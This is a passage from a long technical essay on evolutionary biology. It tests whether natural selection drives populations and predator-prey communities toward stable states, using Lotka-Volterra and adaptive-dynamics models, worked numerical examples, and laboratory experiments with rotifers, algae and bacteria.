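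What selection maximizes also depends on how crowding does its damage. Metz and colleagues consider animals that produce more offspring per year as adults if they mature later, but risk dying before they mature. With juvenile and adult death rates of 0.25 and 0.5 a year when the population is sparse, their equations give three different best ages at maturity:

| Effect of crowding | Best age at maturity |
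|---|---|
| Lowers the birth rate | 5.0 years |
| Raises the death rate equally at all ages | 3.6 years |
| Raises only the juvenile death rate | 3.2 years |

Every row has an optimization principle, but the quantity maximized differs between rows, so a biologist who assumed the wrong quantity would predict the wrong age.

Dieckmann and Ferrière consider exact optimization "infinitely rare" among possible models, because real organisms affect one another's environment in many ways at once. Metz and colleagues suspect that optimization is common in published models because modellers choose simple kinds of crowding. In the journal version, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) likewise conclude that pure optimization works only when the feedback between organisms and environment is particularly simple.

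A condition that never holds exactly may still hold approximately, just as the laws of frictionless motion are useful for a hard ball on ice. Metz and Geritz (2016), in *Frequency dependence 3.0*, therefore study populations in which frequency dependence is weak, and ask how many of the restrictions on the outcome still hold. If phosphate affects algae far more than anything else, the strain that needs least of it will probably win. The approximation is poor when two strains need almost the same amount, because a small difference in something else can then decide which wins.

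### Growth, abundance and resilience

We can't tell from the theorem which useful property of a population, if any, selection will improve. In *Effects of evolution on niche displacement and emergent population properties*, Rohr and Loeuille (2022) worked out the answer for the Lotka-Volterra equations, a standard model of competition. A population of *N* individuals grows at the rate *N*(*r* − *αN*), where *r* is its growth rate without crowding and *α* is the strength of competition. It settles at *N*\* = *r*/*α*. They also looked at resilience, the rate at which the population returns to that level after a small disturbance. In this model, resilience equals *r*.

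The outcome depends on what the evolving trait affects. The table gives the invasion fitness of a rare mutant with trait *y* among residents with trait *x*:

| What the trait affects | Invasion fitness | What selection maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate only | *r*(*y*) − *αN*\*(*x*) | Growth rate, abundance and resilience |
| Growth rate and an individual's sensitivity to crowding | *r*(*y*) − *α*(*y*)*N*\*(*x*) | Abundance only |
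| Growth rate and how strongly particular types compete with each other | *r*(*y*) − *α*(*y*, *x*)*N*\*(*x*) | None of these |

Suppose the trait affects both the growth rate *r* and the sensitivity to crowding *α*. The residents have *r* = 1 per year and *α* = 0.01, so they settle at 100 individuals. A mutant with *r* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.005 can invade, because 0.6 − 0.005 × 100 is positive. It replaces the residents and settles at 120. The population is larger but less resilient, because a small disturbance takes about 14 months to shrink by half instead of 8.

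When the strength of competition depends on both types, all three properties can get worse. Suppose that each resident reduces the growth rate of a mutant with *r* = 0.8 by only 0.006, perhaps because the mutant is taller. The mutant's invasion fitness is 0.8 − 0.006 × 100 = 0.2, so it spreads. If mutants still reduce each other's growth rate by 0.01, their population settles at 0.8 / 0.01 = 80. If each mutant reduces a resident's growth rate by 0.014, the residents cannot come back, because their growth rate would be 1 − 0.014 × 80 = −0.12. Growth rate, abundance and resilience have all dropped by a fifth.

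Rohr and Loeuille think that optimization arguments fail for most traits, but they found one exception. If competition between two types is the product of one type's sensitivity and the other's impact, selection maximizes growth rate divided by sensitivity. They admit that this quantity is rarely of practical interest.

Even the most favourable row holds only if breeding is continuous. Dieckmann and Ferrière give a counterexample with separate generations, in which *N* individuals leave *rN*e<sup>−*αN*</sup> descendants. Selection again maximizes *r*, and the average population size, ln(*r*)/*α*, rises with it. With *α* = 0.001 and *r* = 5, the population settles at about 1,600. With *r* = 20, it averages about 3,000 but overshoots and crashes, and can fall to around 100, where bad luck could easily wipe it out. Selection that optimizes the trait can therefore move the population away from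 the stability that the proposal requires.

### Why an optimum leaves no room for coexistence

If one optimization principle covered all the organisms on a planet, the planet would end up with only one type. If two types persist together in a steady environment *E*, both have a growth rate of zero there, so *ψ* must equal −*φ*(*E*) for both. Unless their values of *ψ* happen to be equal, the type with the higher *ψ* drives out the other. For the same reason, the strains of algae cannot coexist in a lake where only phosphate is scarce.

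Rohr and Loeuille reach this conclusion through niche overlap, which compares competition between types with competition within each type. In their model, overlap is complete whenever selection maximizes growth rate or abundance, so a mutant either fails or takes over. Two types can coexist only if each limits itself more than it limits the other, by enough to offset any difference in their growth.

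Coexistence therefore requires an environment that affects fitness through at least two numbers. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a species whose members can breed once, at age one or age two. Suppose that early breeders have 4 offspring, while late breeders have 10 if they survive the extra year, which half of them do. Late breeders then average 5 offspring, so they spread. If those that wait also crowd one another, their survival falls as they become common. When it reaches 0.4, both strategies average 4 offspring and the population can keep a stable mixture. Crowding among newborns limits the total population, and crowding among those that wait determines the proportion that breed late.

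The proposed target, a stable set of many kinds of living things, therefore can't in general be the maximum of a single function of their traits. This doesn't count against the proposal, because Flint's definition requires an attractor, not a maximum, and the mixtures of early and late breeders and of hawks and doves are both attractors. But a defender can't show that the target is an attractor by pointing to something selection maximizes.

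Even if no mutant can invade a community, evolution may not lead there. Meszéna and colleagues show that in optimization models, populations near an uninvadable type evolve towards it, but that they may not when fitness is frequency-dependent. Suppose that a mutant with trait *y* has invasion fitness (*y* − *x*)(3*x* − *y*) among residents with trait *x*. If the residents are at 0, every mutant's invasion fitness is −*y*<sup>2</sup>, so none can invade. But if the residents are at 0.2, mutants at 0.21 succeed and mutants at 0.19 fail, so the population evolves away from 0. Biologists call a point like 0 a Garden of Eden, because evolution by small steps can never reach it from outside.

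Changing the sign of that formula gives the opposite case. The population still evolves towards 0 from either side, but once it is there, mutants on both sides can invade. It then splits into two types that evolve apart, a process called evolutionary branching. In a simulation by Rohr and Loeuille, the total population and its resilience both rose after such a split, as the two types competed less, but neither quantity reached its maximum.

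Until it branches, a population can have a Lyapunov function (a quantity that gradual evolution always increases) even without an optimization principle. With one trait, the modeller can construct this function by adding up the strength of selection along the trait's range. With several traits, this works only if, for every pair, each trait has the same effect on selection for the other. *Symmetric competition as a general model for single-species adaptive dynamics* (2012) proves that models meeting this condition are equivalent to models in which any two types harm each other equally. In models that don't meet it, the traits may evolve in cycles.

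### Evolutionary suicide

Selection can also drive a population to extinction in a constant environment. Dieckmann and Ferrière call this evolutionary suicide when the population evolves to a point beyond which it cannot survive. Evolutionary suicide requires mutants that do well among the residents but could not persist on their own.

In a model by Mats Gyllenberg and Kalle Parvinen (2001), larger animals win more contests but, beyond some size, have fewer young, and sparse populations reproduce poorly, for example because mates are hard to find. For illustration, let *N* be the population in hundreds of animals, *b* the highest possible birth rate, *bN*/(1 + *N*) the actual birth rate, and 0.4 + 0.1*N* the death rate. When *b* = 1, births and deaths balance at 400 animals. If evolving to be larger lowers *b* to 0.9, they balance at 200. If *b* falls below 0.9, deaths exceed births at every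 population size.

Selection can push the population past this edge. Suppose that a slightly larger mutant has *b* = 0.89, but competition from every hundred smaller residents adds only 0.095 to its death rate, instead of 0.1. Among 200 residents, its birth rate is 0.593 and its death rate is 0.590, so it spreads. Once all the animals are large, none has an advantage in contests, so the effect of competition returns to 0.1 per hundred animals and the population dies out.

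The sudden drop from 200 to 0 is essential. If the population shrank smoothly to zero as its trait approached the edge, a mutant there would have almost no competitors. Only its own ability to grow would matter, and selection would favour mutants on the safe side of the edge. In other models, a population can keep shrinking without reaching such an edge, until a run of bad luck drives it extinct.

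If heritable differences are removed, as the test requires, the population stays at 400 and recovers from small disturbances, so selection destroys its stability. On a whole planet, the other species could still settle down after one was lost, and the colleague who made the proposal accepted such losses. A planet with only this species would be a more serious problem, but the viability condition keeps it out of the basin because the animals in the model could never increase from low numbers. The condition would not exclude a species that could do so at first but lost the ability through selection.

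Sex does not reliably prevent evolutionary suicide. Dieckmann and Ferrière simulated a sexual population whose size trait depended on ten genes, and it also evolved past the largest size at which it could persist and died out. When individuals varied more, the population stayed near that limit for a while, because the deaths of the largest animals left more room for the smaller ones. They also report a model of fishing by Bruno Ernande and colleagues in which a constant catch selects for earlier maturity until the stock collapses.

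Most of the evidence comes from models like these, but some comes from an experiment with bacteria. Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer (2003) studied *Myxococcus xanthus*, whose cells survive starvation by gathering and forming spores. They mixed normal cells with cheaters, which form spores poorly by themselves but do well among normal cells, and put the mixtures through repeated cycles of starvation and growth. Some cheaters persisted without doing much damage and others died out, but in some mixtures the cheaters spread and the population went extinct. The experiment shows that selection can favour a type that destroys its population. Because the researchers supplied the cheaters, it doesn't show how often such types arise and spread in nature.

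## Predators and prey

The colleague's main evidence for her proposal was that predators and prey evolve into balance, with about equal ability to survive. This implies both that the two populations settle and that selection makes them settle. One can first check whether the populations settle in models where neither species evolves.

### Numbers when neither species evolves

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed the oldest of these models in the 1920s. Let *N* be the number of prey per hectare and *P* the number of predators. Without predators, the prey multiply at the rate *r*. Each predator catches *aN* prey a month, where *a* is the attack rate, and turns each catch into *e* new predators. Predators die at the rate *m*:

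d*N*/d*t* = *rN* − *aNP*

d*P*/d*t* = *eaNP* − *mP*

With *r* = 1, *a* = 0.1, *e* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.5, the populations stay constant if they start at 25 prey and 10 predators. From any other starting point with both species present, they cycle. When prey are plentiful, the predators multiply until they eat prey faster than the prey can breed. Most of the predators then starve, which lets the prey recover.

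The size of the cycle depends on the starting point, because the equations conserve the quantity

*V* = *eaN* − *m* ln *N* + *aP* − *r* ln *P*

The two prey terms change at the rate (*eaN* − *m*)(*r* − *aP*), and the two predator terms change at the opposite rate. *V* is therefore constant, like the energy of a pendulum without friction. If the populations start at 25 prey and 5 predators, the prey swing between about 9 and 54 and the predators between 5 and 18. If a disease kills half the predators when they are at their lowest, the prey then swing between about 3 and 88 and the predators between 2.5 and 26. Like the satellite after a push, the populations never return to their old cycle.

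The result changes if the prey also limit themselves, for example by running short of grass. Suppose their growth rate without predators falls from 1 to zero as their number rises to 100. The two populations then settle at 25 prey and 7.5 predators from any start that includes both species. This can be proved with the Lyapunov function 0.2(*N* − 25 ln *N*) + *P* − 7.5 ln *P*, which falls at the rate 0.002(*N* − 25)<sup>2</sup> until the populations come to rest. Near the resting point, each cycle is about a quarter as wide as the one before. Marrow, Dieckmann and Law (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics of predator prey systems*, use a similar model and cite a 1979 proof by Harrison that its numbers always settle.

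A limit on how fast each predator can eat makes the two populations less stable. Suppose each catch occupies a predator for 0.2 months, so that it can eat at most 5 prey a month. In Michael Rosenzweig and Robert MacArthur's model, the pair above still settles, now at 50 prey and 10 predators. But if more grass raises the limit on prey numbers from 100 to above 150, both populations cycle forever. Predators that are already eating almost as fast as they can hardly eat more when prey become common, so each prey animal's risk of being eaten falls as the herd grows, and the herd overshoots. Unlike Lotka and Volterra's cycles, this one is an attractor, so populations that start inside or outside it spiral towards it, and they return to it after a disturbance.

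None of these models includes heritable differences. When a model limits the growth of the prey, feeding, breeding and crowding alone bring the populations to steady numbers or a lasting cycle. Steady numbers of wolves and hares are therefore not evidence that selection has brought them into balance.

### Selection for better hunting

The prey have a limit of 100, and predators never get full. To add selection, suppose that a mutant predator with an attack rate of 0.2 appears among residents with a rate of 0.1. With 25 prey per hectare, the mutants' birth rate is 0.2 × 0.2 × 25 = 1 a month and their death rate is 0.5, so they spread. They reduce the prey to 12.5, which is too few to sustain the residents, and then settle at about 4.4 predators. The better hunters replace the residents, leaving fewer predators and fewer prey than before.

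The same thing happens each time the attack rate doubles:

| Attack rate | Prey per hectare | Predators per hectare | Months for a small disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 4.4 | 11 |
| 0.4 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 44 |

In this model, predators are most numerous at an attack rate of 0.05, but selection raises the rate past that value. The predator type that can live on the fewest prey wins, as did the alga that could live on the least phosphate. Selection also makes both populations slower to recover from a disturbance.

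Natural selection can even stop predator and prey numbers from settling. In the model where each catch takes 0.2 months and the limit on prey is 100, predators with an attack rate of 0.1 keep steady numbers. If the rate doubles to 0.2, both populations cycle. Predators with the higher rate still replace the old type, because they catch more at every density of prey.

The two species in each row of the table are "equal" in the sense that both have a growth rate of zero. The same is true of any two populations with steady numbers, however well or badly the predator hunts, so this equality is not evidence of their relative ability. It also requires no evolution.

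### Restraint and the sorting of communities

The colleague relied on extinction to remove predators that are too good at hunting. In the equations, the prey never quite reach zero, but real animals come in whole numbers. On an island of ten hectares, the last row of the table corresponds to about 31 prey and 12 predators, few enough for a bad winter to kill them all. If many islands have such pairs of species, the pairs with the most efficient predators will tend to disappear first, leaving those with less efficient predators.

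This differs from selection within each island, where better hunters spread until the population there dies out. A predator that spares a hare gains nothing if its neighbour eats it. Restraint can persist only if populations in which it is common last longer and send out more colonists.

Extinction favours restrained predators only when migration between islands is rare enough. Suppose greedy predators exhaust the prey on their island and die out after 20 years on average, while restrained ones rarely do. Greedy predators also take over any restrained population they reach. If migrants from a greedy island take over another island every 10 years, each greedy island produces two more before it dies out, and greed spreads. If this happens only once in 50 years, each produces an average of 0.4, and greed disappears from all the islands.

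*Social Bacteriophages*, a review of viruses that infect bacteria, describes the same conflict. More infectious variants outcompete restrained ones in the same group, but may use up all their hosts. Where the viruses do not disperse far, groups of restrained variants eventually outlast groups of more infectious ones. The review compares this to the evolution of altruism, which also depends on whom an individual's behaviour affects.

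Ecologists call predators "prudent" if they catch enough to maintain their numbers without endangering their food supply. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* (Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg, 2022) reports that biologists dismissed the evolution of prudence in the 1970s for reasons that modern theory no longer supports. Since then, models of one predator and one prey spread over many linked sites have repeatedly produced prudent predators, but they also predict violent population swings that ecologists seldom see.

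Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg found another route in models of whole food webs, one that doesn't involve the swings. Two prey species with a shared predator can harm each other even if they never compete for food, because each helps to feed the animals that eat the other. An aggressive predator strengthens this effect, so some of its prey species disappear and it loses part of its food. This is close to the colleague's mechanism, and the two ecologists argue that patterns in lakes, in seas and on land fit their predictions. Their work gives her argument its best theoretical support, but the losses occur across a food web, not between members of one population.

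Prey can also appear to be spared because they have evolved. Marrow and colleagues suggest that predators select for prey whose way of life reduces the effect of predation on their reproduction. They cite an experiment by Edley and Law (1988) that confirmed such a process in the water flea *Daphnia magna*. An observer who saw a predator living for years alongside plentiful prey might conclude that the predator was restrained, even though the prey had evolved.

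### Arms races

If prey evolve too, they can offset improvements in the predator. Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, described how an adaptation on one side can select for a counter-adaptation on the other, which may lead to runaway escalation. They also argued that selection is usually stronger on the prey, and named this the life-dinner principle. Their example, quoted in Wiktionary's entry *life-dinner principle*, is a rabbit that outruns a fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner.

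There is some fossil evidence of evolutionary races between predators and prey. Marrow and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Robert Bakker of early mammals, from the Paleocene to the middle of the Eocene. Both plant-eaters and meat-eaters in open country evolved limbs better suited to running, and the prey appear to have changed faster. Marrow and colleagues caution that evidence for such races is hard to find.

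The principle does not hold for every pair, even in the simple model, because selection on the prey grows stronger as the predator improves. At an attack rate of 0.1, prey that are 10% harder to catch gain 0.075 a month in growth rate, while predators that are 10% better at catching gain 0.05. At an attack rate of 0.05, both gain 0.05 a month. At 0.03, the prey gain only about 0.017, because predators are too rare and too poor at catching prey to matter much.

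This could produce a balance like the one the colleague described. Suppose each species improves at a speed proportional to the strength of selection on it. If the predators get ahead, the prey evolve faster and catch up, and if the prey get ahead, their evolution slows. The attack rate settles at 0.05, with 50 prey and 10 predators, while both species keep improving. Selection keeps the numbers steady, so this version of the model passes the fourth test.

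However, the two species balance only under some assumptions about how fast they evolve. A larger population produces more mutants, so 50 prey would produce five times as many as 10 predators. If the speed of evolution is proportional to population size as well as to selection, the prey evolve five times as fast as the predators at every attack rate. The attack rate then falls below 0.025, where even 100 prey per hectare cannot support the predators, and the predators die out. If predators had, say, ten times as many useful mutations per animal, the attack rate would rise without end.

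### Models in which evolution stops, cycles or ends in extinction

Traits such as speed and size cannot increase forever, since bones break and large bodies need more food. *Evolutionary cycling in predator-prey interactions* (Dieckmann, Law and Marrow, 1995) therefore models body size with limits. In the model, prey of intermediate size do best when there are no predators. Predators hunt most successfully when their size is suited to that of the prey, so prey benefit from being a size that the predators are poorly suited to hunt. Birth and death rates determine which mutants succeed, and each successful mutant replaces the previous type.

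They found three outcomes:

- Both sizes reach fixed values and stop changing. In one version there are two such endpoints, and the starting sizes determine which one the pair reaches.
- The prey evolve to a size at which the predators cannot catch enough to live. The predators die out, and the prey then evolve to the size that suits them best without predators.
- Both sizes rise and fall in a repeating cycle, without any change in the outside environment.

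The cycle is an example of Red Queen dynamics, in which evolution continues without end in a constant environment. In 1987, Rosenzweig and colleagues concluded that such evolution depends on traits that have no upper limit and for which more is always better. Dieckmann, Law and Marrow later showed that traits with limits are enough, because two species can keep evolving in response to each other while their traits repeat the same cycle.

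*The Dynamical Theory of Coevolution* (Dieckmann 1997) details the conditions needed for this cycling. Predators have to kill enough prey to push them away from their preferred size. But predators must not be so efficient at turning prey into young that they can live well on prey of the wrong size, since they would then have no need to follow. The prey also have to evolve fast enough to stay ahead. Outside this range, the pair either stops evolving or cannot coexist. The cycles remained in models with chance births and deaths, and in models that allowed several types in each species at once.

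Even when the sizes stop evolving, the predators do not reach the best size for hunting. In Marrow and colleagues' example, predators benefit most from each encounter when both species have a size of 0.5 on the model's scale. Prey also suffer most at that size, and the two species settle at other sizes, a compromise between the opposing pressures.

The same question arises for communities of more than two species. Nils Stenseth and John Maynard Smith examined it in 1984 by measuring each species' lag, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible type under present conditions. A species reduces its own lag by evolving, but this can increase the lag of others. Suppose that two species take turns, and that each unit of improvement in one increases the other's lag by 0.8 units. The improvements are then 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and evolution slows towards a stop. If the figure is 1.2,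 the improvements grow. They stay the same size only if it is exactly 1, which is close to Van Valen's assumption that a gain for one species is an equal loss for the rest.

Stenseth and Maynard Smith concluded that evolution in a constant environment could either stop or continue. Nordbotten and Stenseth (2016), in *Asymmetric ecological conditions favor Red-Queen type of continued evolution over stasis*, reached the same conclusion with a more general model and found that asymmetry between species favours continued evolution. This matches the pattern in single species, where a Lyapunov function exists if competing types harm each other equally but may not exist otherwise. Predation is asymmetric, because what helps one side harms the other. If the result also holds in nature, predators and prey are among the species least likely to stop evolving, which made them an unfortunate choice of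 main example.

The theory is still hard to apply to any particular community. In *Eco-evolutionary Red Queen dynamics regulate biodiversity in a metabolite-driven microbial system*, Bonachela, Wortel and Stenseth (2017) wrote that nobody satisfactorily understood what triggers Red Queen dynamics, more than four decades after Van Valen's work. They attributed this partly to models too complicated to guide an experiment, and proposed a simpler one that microbiologists could try to reproduce in the laboratory.

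### Early experiments that ended in extinction

The first laboratory tests went against the claim about numbers. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), Gause describes keeping the single-celled animal *Paramecium caudatum* with its single-celled predator, *Didinium nasutum*. The predators ate all the *Paramecium* and then starved. If some prey could hide in sediment at the bottom of the tube, the predators starved first and the hidden prey multiplied. Gause reports in *Experimental Demonstration of Volterra's Periodic Oscillations in the Numbers of Animals* that the two species fluctuated repeatedly only if he allowed immigration from outside.

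Under the colleague's definition, these extinctions count as successes because the bacteria left in the tube can reach a stable state. But the predators did not evolve to match their prey before the extinctions, which came within a few days and left little time for evolution. In Gause's other experiment, the immigrants came from outside the system, so the fluctuations do not show that a predator and its prey could persist by themselves.

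Leo Luckinbill later kept *Didinium* alive for longer with a related prey, *Paramecium aurelia*, by thickening the liquid with methyl cellulose so that predators and prey met less often (*Coexistence in laboratory populations of Paramecium aurelia and its predator Didinium nasutum*, 1973). Both populations went through several swings, which grew wider until the predator died out. When he gave the prey extra bacteria to eat, the prey died out instead.

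In *The effects of space and enrichment on a predator-prey system*, Luckinbill (1974) compared containers of different sizes. In small ones, the predators caught all the prey. In large ones, a few prey escaped and both species survived, unless he again added plenty of bacteria for the prey to eat. These results agree with the model in which predators eat their fill, where more food for the prey makes the population swings wider. They also mean that space and food determined whether both species survived, and that neither species had to change.

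### Lasting cycles in rotifers and algae

The best evidence that predators and prey can persist by themselves comes from rotifers, tiny freshwater animals that eat single-celled algae. In *Long-term cyclic persistence in an experimental predator–prey system*, Blasius, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) kept both in chemostats, vessels with a steady inflow of fresh nutrients and an equal outflow of liquid. One pair of populations lasted for more than a year under constant conditions, through over 50 cycles, or about 300 rotifer generations.

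Across five trials with the same two species, a cycle lasted 6.7 days on average. For 66% of the combined 965 days, the cycles were regular, and the rotifers followed the algae by about a quarter of a cycle, as the classical models predict. These regular stretches typically lasted 58 days. Irregular spells, typically of 23 days, separated them, and during these both species still fluctuated but without a consistent lag between them. In the longest trial, the pair was regular from day 100 to day 131, irregular for the next month, and then regular again without any intervention.

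These returns are evidence of a real attractor. In another trial, the researchers made liquid flow through the vessel faster, and the cycles died out, as a model of an attracting cycle predicts. Their model, which included no evolution in either species, reproduced a 6.8-day cycle and produced irregular spells when they added random variation. A pair of populations can therefore pass the recovery test without selection, though here they return to a cycle rather than to steady numbers.

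Evolution may nevertheless have caused the irregular spells. Bengfort, van Velzen and Gaedke (2017) pointed out that neither the classical models nor models in which only the prey evolve predict such spells. In *Quantifying the capacity for contemporary trait changes to drive intermittent predator–prey cycles*, van Velzen (2022) compared 16 models and found irregular spells often when both species changed, but very rarely when only one did. Random variation is the simpler explanation, since Blasius and colleagues reproduced the pattern with it alone. To decide between the two explanations, someone would have to count the heritable types of algae and rotifers during an irregular spell.

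### What happens when the prey evolve

Other experiments with rotifers and algae compared cultures that could evolve with cultures that could not, which is almost exactly the fourth test. Researchers started some chemostats with a single clone of algae, with no heritable differences, and others with several clones. Some clones were harder for rotifers to eat but competed less well for nutrients. With one clone, the population cycles were short and the rotifers peaked a quarter of a cycle after the algae. With several clones, the cycles were much longer, and rotifers were most common when algae were scarcest.

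Selection in the algae explains the difference. When rotifers are abundant, well-defended algae spread, and the rotifers go hungry even as the algae recover. Once most rotifers have died, less defended algae grow faster and take over, which feeds the rotifers again. *Cryptic Population Dynamics* (2007) reports that other explanations, such as changes in the food value of the algae, did not account for the long cycles. Selection changed the attractor, but the populations cycled even without selection.

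The same report describes cultures in which selection hid the cycle. As one type of alga became rarer, the other became more common by almost the same amount, so the total number of algae stayed nearly constant while the number of rotifers rose and fell. Someone who counted only algae would have placed them in the proposed target, although the proportions of their heritable types kept changing.

Selection on the prey can also save the predator. In *Change in prey genotype frequency rescues predator from extinction* (2022), researchers gave rotifers two clones of algae, one defended and one undefended, at several salt concentrations. At one concentration, the rotifers declined and then recovered when both clones were present. With only one clone, the algae could not evolve, and the rotifers either kept declining or increased from the start. The recovery followed an increase in the undefended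 algae. This is a clear case of heritable differences helping a community persist, but the recovery occurred only at that concentration, and the experiment was too short to show where the numbers would settle.

Prey do not usually evolve perfect defences. *Outer membrane changes enable evolutionary escape from bacterial predation* (2026) describes 24 lines of *E. coli*, eight without predators and eight each under low and high pressure from *Bdellovibrio*, a bacterium that preys on other bacteria. After 15 rounds of predation and recovery, all eight lines under high pressure and five of those under low pressure grew significantly better among predators than their ancestor had. Only two grew as well among predators as the ancestor did without them. Prey can evidently evolve enough resistance to grow better among predators while still leaving food for them. Fifteen rounds are too few to show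 whether the two sides would have stayed matched.

The result closest to her proposal comes from bacteria and the flagellates (single-celled swimmers) that eat them. According to *Shifts from cooperative to individual-based predation defense determine microbial predator-prey dynamics* (2023), their numbers rose and fell sharply at first but became steady after about four weeks, with around 100,000 flagellates per millilitre. Two forms of the bacterium remained, single cells and long filaments. The researchers varied the initial predation pressure a hundredfold, but this made no difference after the sixth day. So cultures with a range of starting points reached one small set of outcomes, in which both the numbers and the forms were stable. It is less certain that selection was responsible, because some bacteria can grow into filaments without genetic change.

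### Whether a cycle can be a target

In these models and experiments, most lasting pairs cycle, so the proposal depends heavily on whether a cycle can be a target. Like the hypercycle, a predator-prey cycle meets the definition in *The ground of optimization* if disturbed populations return to it. The rotifer cycles meet this condition, but Lotka and Volterra's original cycles do not.

The target must be the whole loop, regardless of when the pair reaches each point on it. In the models of evolving body size, the effect of a random push away from the loop fades, but a push along the loop leaves the pair ahead of or behind its old schedule. Two ponds with identical rotifers could therefore follow the same cycle and never peak on the same day. The loop is still much smaller than its basin because it includes only certain combinations of predator and prey numbers.

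The proposal's wording is stricter than Flint's definition, because "approximately stable" numbers are hard to reconcile with a population that falls by nine tenths and recovers every week. A defender could instead require only that each species stay between fixed limits (permanence), or use averages over a whole cycle. Either change would allow the proposal to cover the rotifers. An evolutionary cycle is harder to accommodate because body sizes keep changing and no type is permanent, so the target would have to be a fixed sequence of types.

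Predator and prey numbers can cycle without the types in each population changing. *Toward ecoevolutionary dynamics* (Sigmund and Holt, 2021) discusses an analysis by Grunert and colleagues of when a type is evolutionarily stable while interactions between species make its numbers fluctuate. To spread, a rare mutant then has to do better on average over the whole cycle, since a gain when prey are plentiful may not make up for a loss when they are scarce. If no available mutant does, the types stay the same.

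Cycles also carry a risk that steady numbers do not, because a type can disappear at each low point. For example, a type with a 1% chance of being lost at each low point has only about a 37% chance of lasting 100 cycles, which take less than two years at the rotifers' pace. Schenk, Schulenburg and Traulsen (2020) point out in *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?* that much of the theory ignores this risk by assuming infinitely large populations.

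## Climate shifts, mass extinctions and other disturbances

The rotifers and algae returned to their cycle in vessels where the researchers kept conditions constant. But a planet's climate changes, and the colleague thought life would absorb such changes too. What counts as recovery depends on whether a disturbance passes, lasts or keeps growing.

### What recovery would mean

A passing shock leaves the background conditions as they were. For example, a large volcanic eruption may cool the climate for two or three years. Life recovers in the same sense as the ball in the valley, by returning to the old target set.

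A lasting change can make the old target unreachable. If a lake turns permanently salty, its freshwater fish cannot come back, so life there can no longer reach any target that lists those fish. A target defined by a general rule, such as "no available species can invade", may still include some communities in the salty lake, and one can ask whether life reaches them.

During steady environmental change, such as thousands of years of warming, the target keeps moving, and populations can at best follow it at a distance. Similarly, if someone drags a valley through still air at a constant speed, air resistance holds a ball in it partway up the rear slope. Recovery here means that the distance stops growing while the population is still large enough to survive.

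The same event can belong to different classes for different organisms. A four-year drought is a passing shock for an oak, but it can last more than a thousand bacterial generations.

### Chasing a moving optimum

Biologists usually model a drifting environment with a single trait, such as flowering date, whose optimum value moves. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reviews these models. Trait values in the population follow a bell curve. An individual's fitness falls with its distance from the optimum and is proportional to exp(−distance²/2*ω*²). Selection is weak when *ω*² is large.

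Let the unit be one standard deviation of the trait, so that the trait's variance is 1, and let *ω*² be 20. A plant that flowers 3 units from the optimum then has about 80% of the best possible fitness. If *L* is the gap between the optimum and the population's average, averaging over all the plants gives a mean fitness proportional to

exp(−*L*²/2*V*), where *V* = *ω*² + trait variance = 21

The average moves each generation by the heritable variance times the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness, which is *L*/*V*. If the heritable variance is 0.4 and *V* is 21, the average closes 0.4/21, or about 1.9%, of the gap *L* each generation.

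Now let the optimum move by *k* units a generation. At first the gap is small and 1.9% of it is almost nothing, so the population falls behind. As the gap widens, the same percentage amounts to more, until it equals *k*. From then on the gap stays at

*L* = *kV*/(heritable variance)

The outcome depends on how fast the population could grow at the optimum. The last column of the table assumes that it could grow by at most half each generation.

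| Drift per generation | Lasting gap | Share of maximum fitness | Growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 99% | 1.49 |
| 0.05 | 2.6 | 85% | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 52% | 0.78 |

The population in the last row dies out. It has plenty of genetic variation and is evolving as fast as the optimum moves. It dies because almost every individual, including the better adapted ones, is too far from the optimum. Setting the growth factor to 1 gives the fastest drift that a population can survive:

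*k*<sub>c</sub> = (heritable variance/*V*) × √(2*V* ln *R*)

Here *R* is the growth factor at the optimum. With *R* = 1.5, the critical rate is about 0.079 units a generation.

The danger is hard to see in advance because the population can still grow until the gap reaches the fatal width, which takes about 80 generations at a drift of 0.1. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, warn that a population changing at a steady pace may appear to be keeping up while it falls further behind.

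Weak selection can drive a population extinct because it lets the population fall far from the optimum before selection becomes strong enough to move it. If *ω*² is 100 instead of 20, a drift of 0.05 produces a gap of 12.6 units and cuts fitness to 45%, so a population that would have survived under stronger selection dies out.

A sudden jump in the optimum can be less dangerous than a drift that leaves a lasting gap of the same size. Suppose the optimum jumps by 5.25 units, the lasting gap in the last row of the table, and then stays there. The population shrinks for 13 generations, to about a fifth of its original size, and then grows again because the gap keeps closing. After a jump twice as large, however, a population of 10,000 would fall below one individual within five generations.

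Real climates change at varying speeds. *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) proves that the gap between a population and its optimum stays bounded whenever the optimum's speed is bounded, and extends the constant-speed result, a fixed lag, to several traits at once. The proof relies on selection towards the optimum that keeps strengthening with distance. Chevin and Bridle (2025), in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, describe models in which selection does not strengthen in step with distance. These models have a tipping point, beyond which the gap grows until the population is extinct.

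Where a population settles can also depend on its history. *Stability and response of polygenic traits to stabilizing selection and mutation* (2014) reports that a population settles further from the optimum, and with less genetic variation, when the optimum moves slowly and then stops than when it shifts rapidly.

### How fast a drift real populations could follow

Kopp and Matuszewski think populations can probably only rarely sustain genetic change above 0.1 standard deviations a generation. Pagel and colleagues give a lower figure, 0.02 to 0.04. They simulated 119,984 populations of 1,000 individuals, drawing heritability, mutation and trait variance from surveys of natural populations. Only 5.1% kept up with the moving optimum for 240,000 generations. These typically changed by about 0.03 standard deviations a generation, or 0.019 after adjustment for their unusually high supply of new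 mutations.

Most of the simulated optima moved by more than half a standard deviation a generation, so the 5.1% is not an estimate of the share of real species that could keep up. The sustainable rate is more useful, though it may be too high, since the simulation refilled each population to 1,000 after every generation that left survivors.

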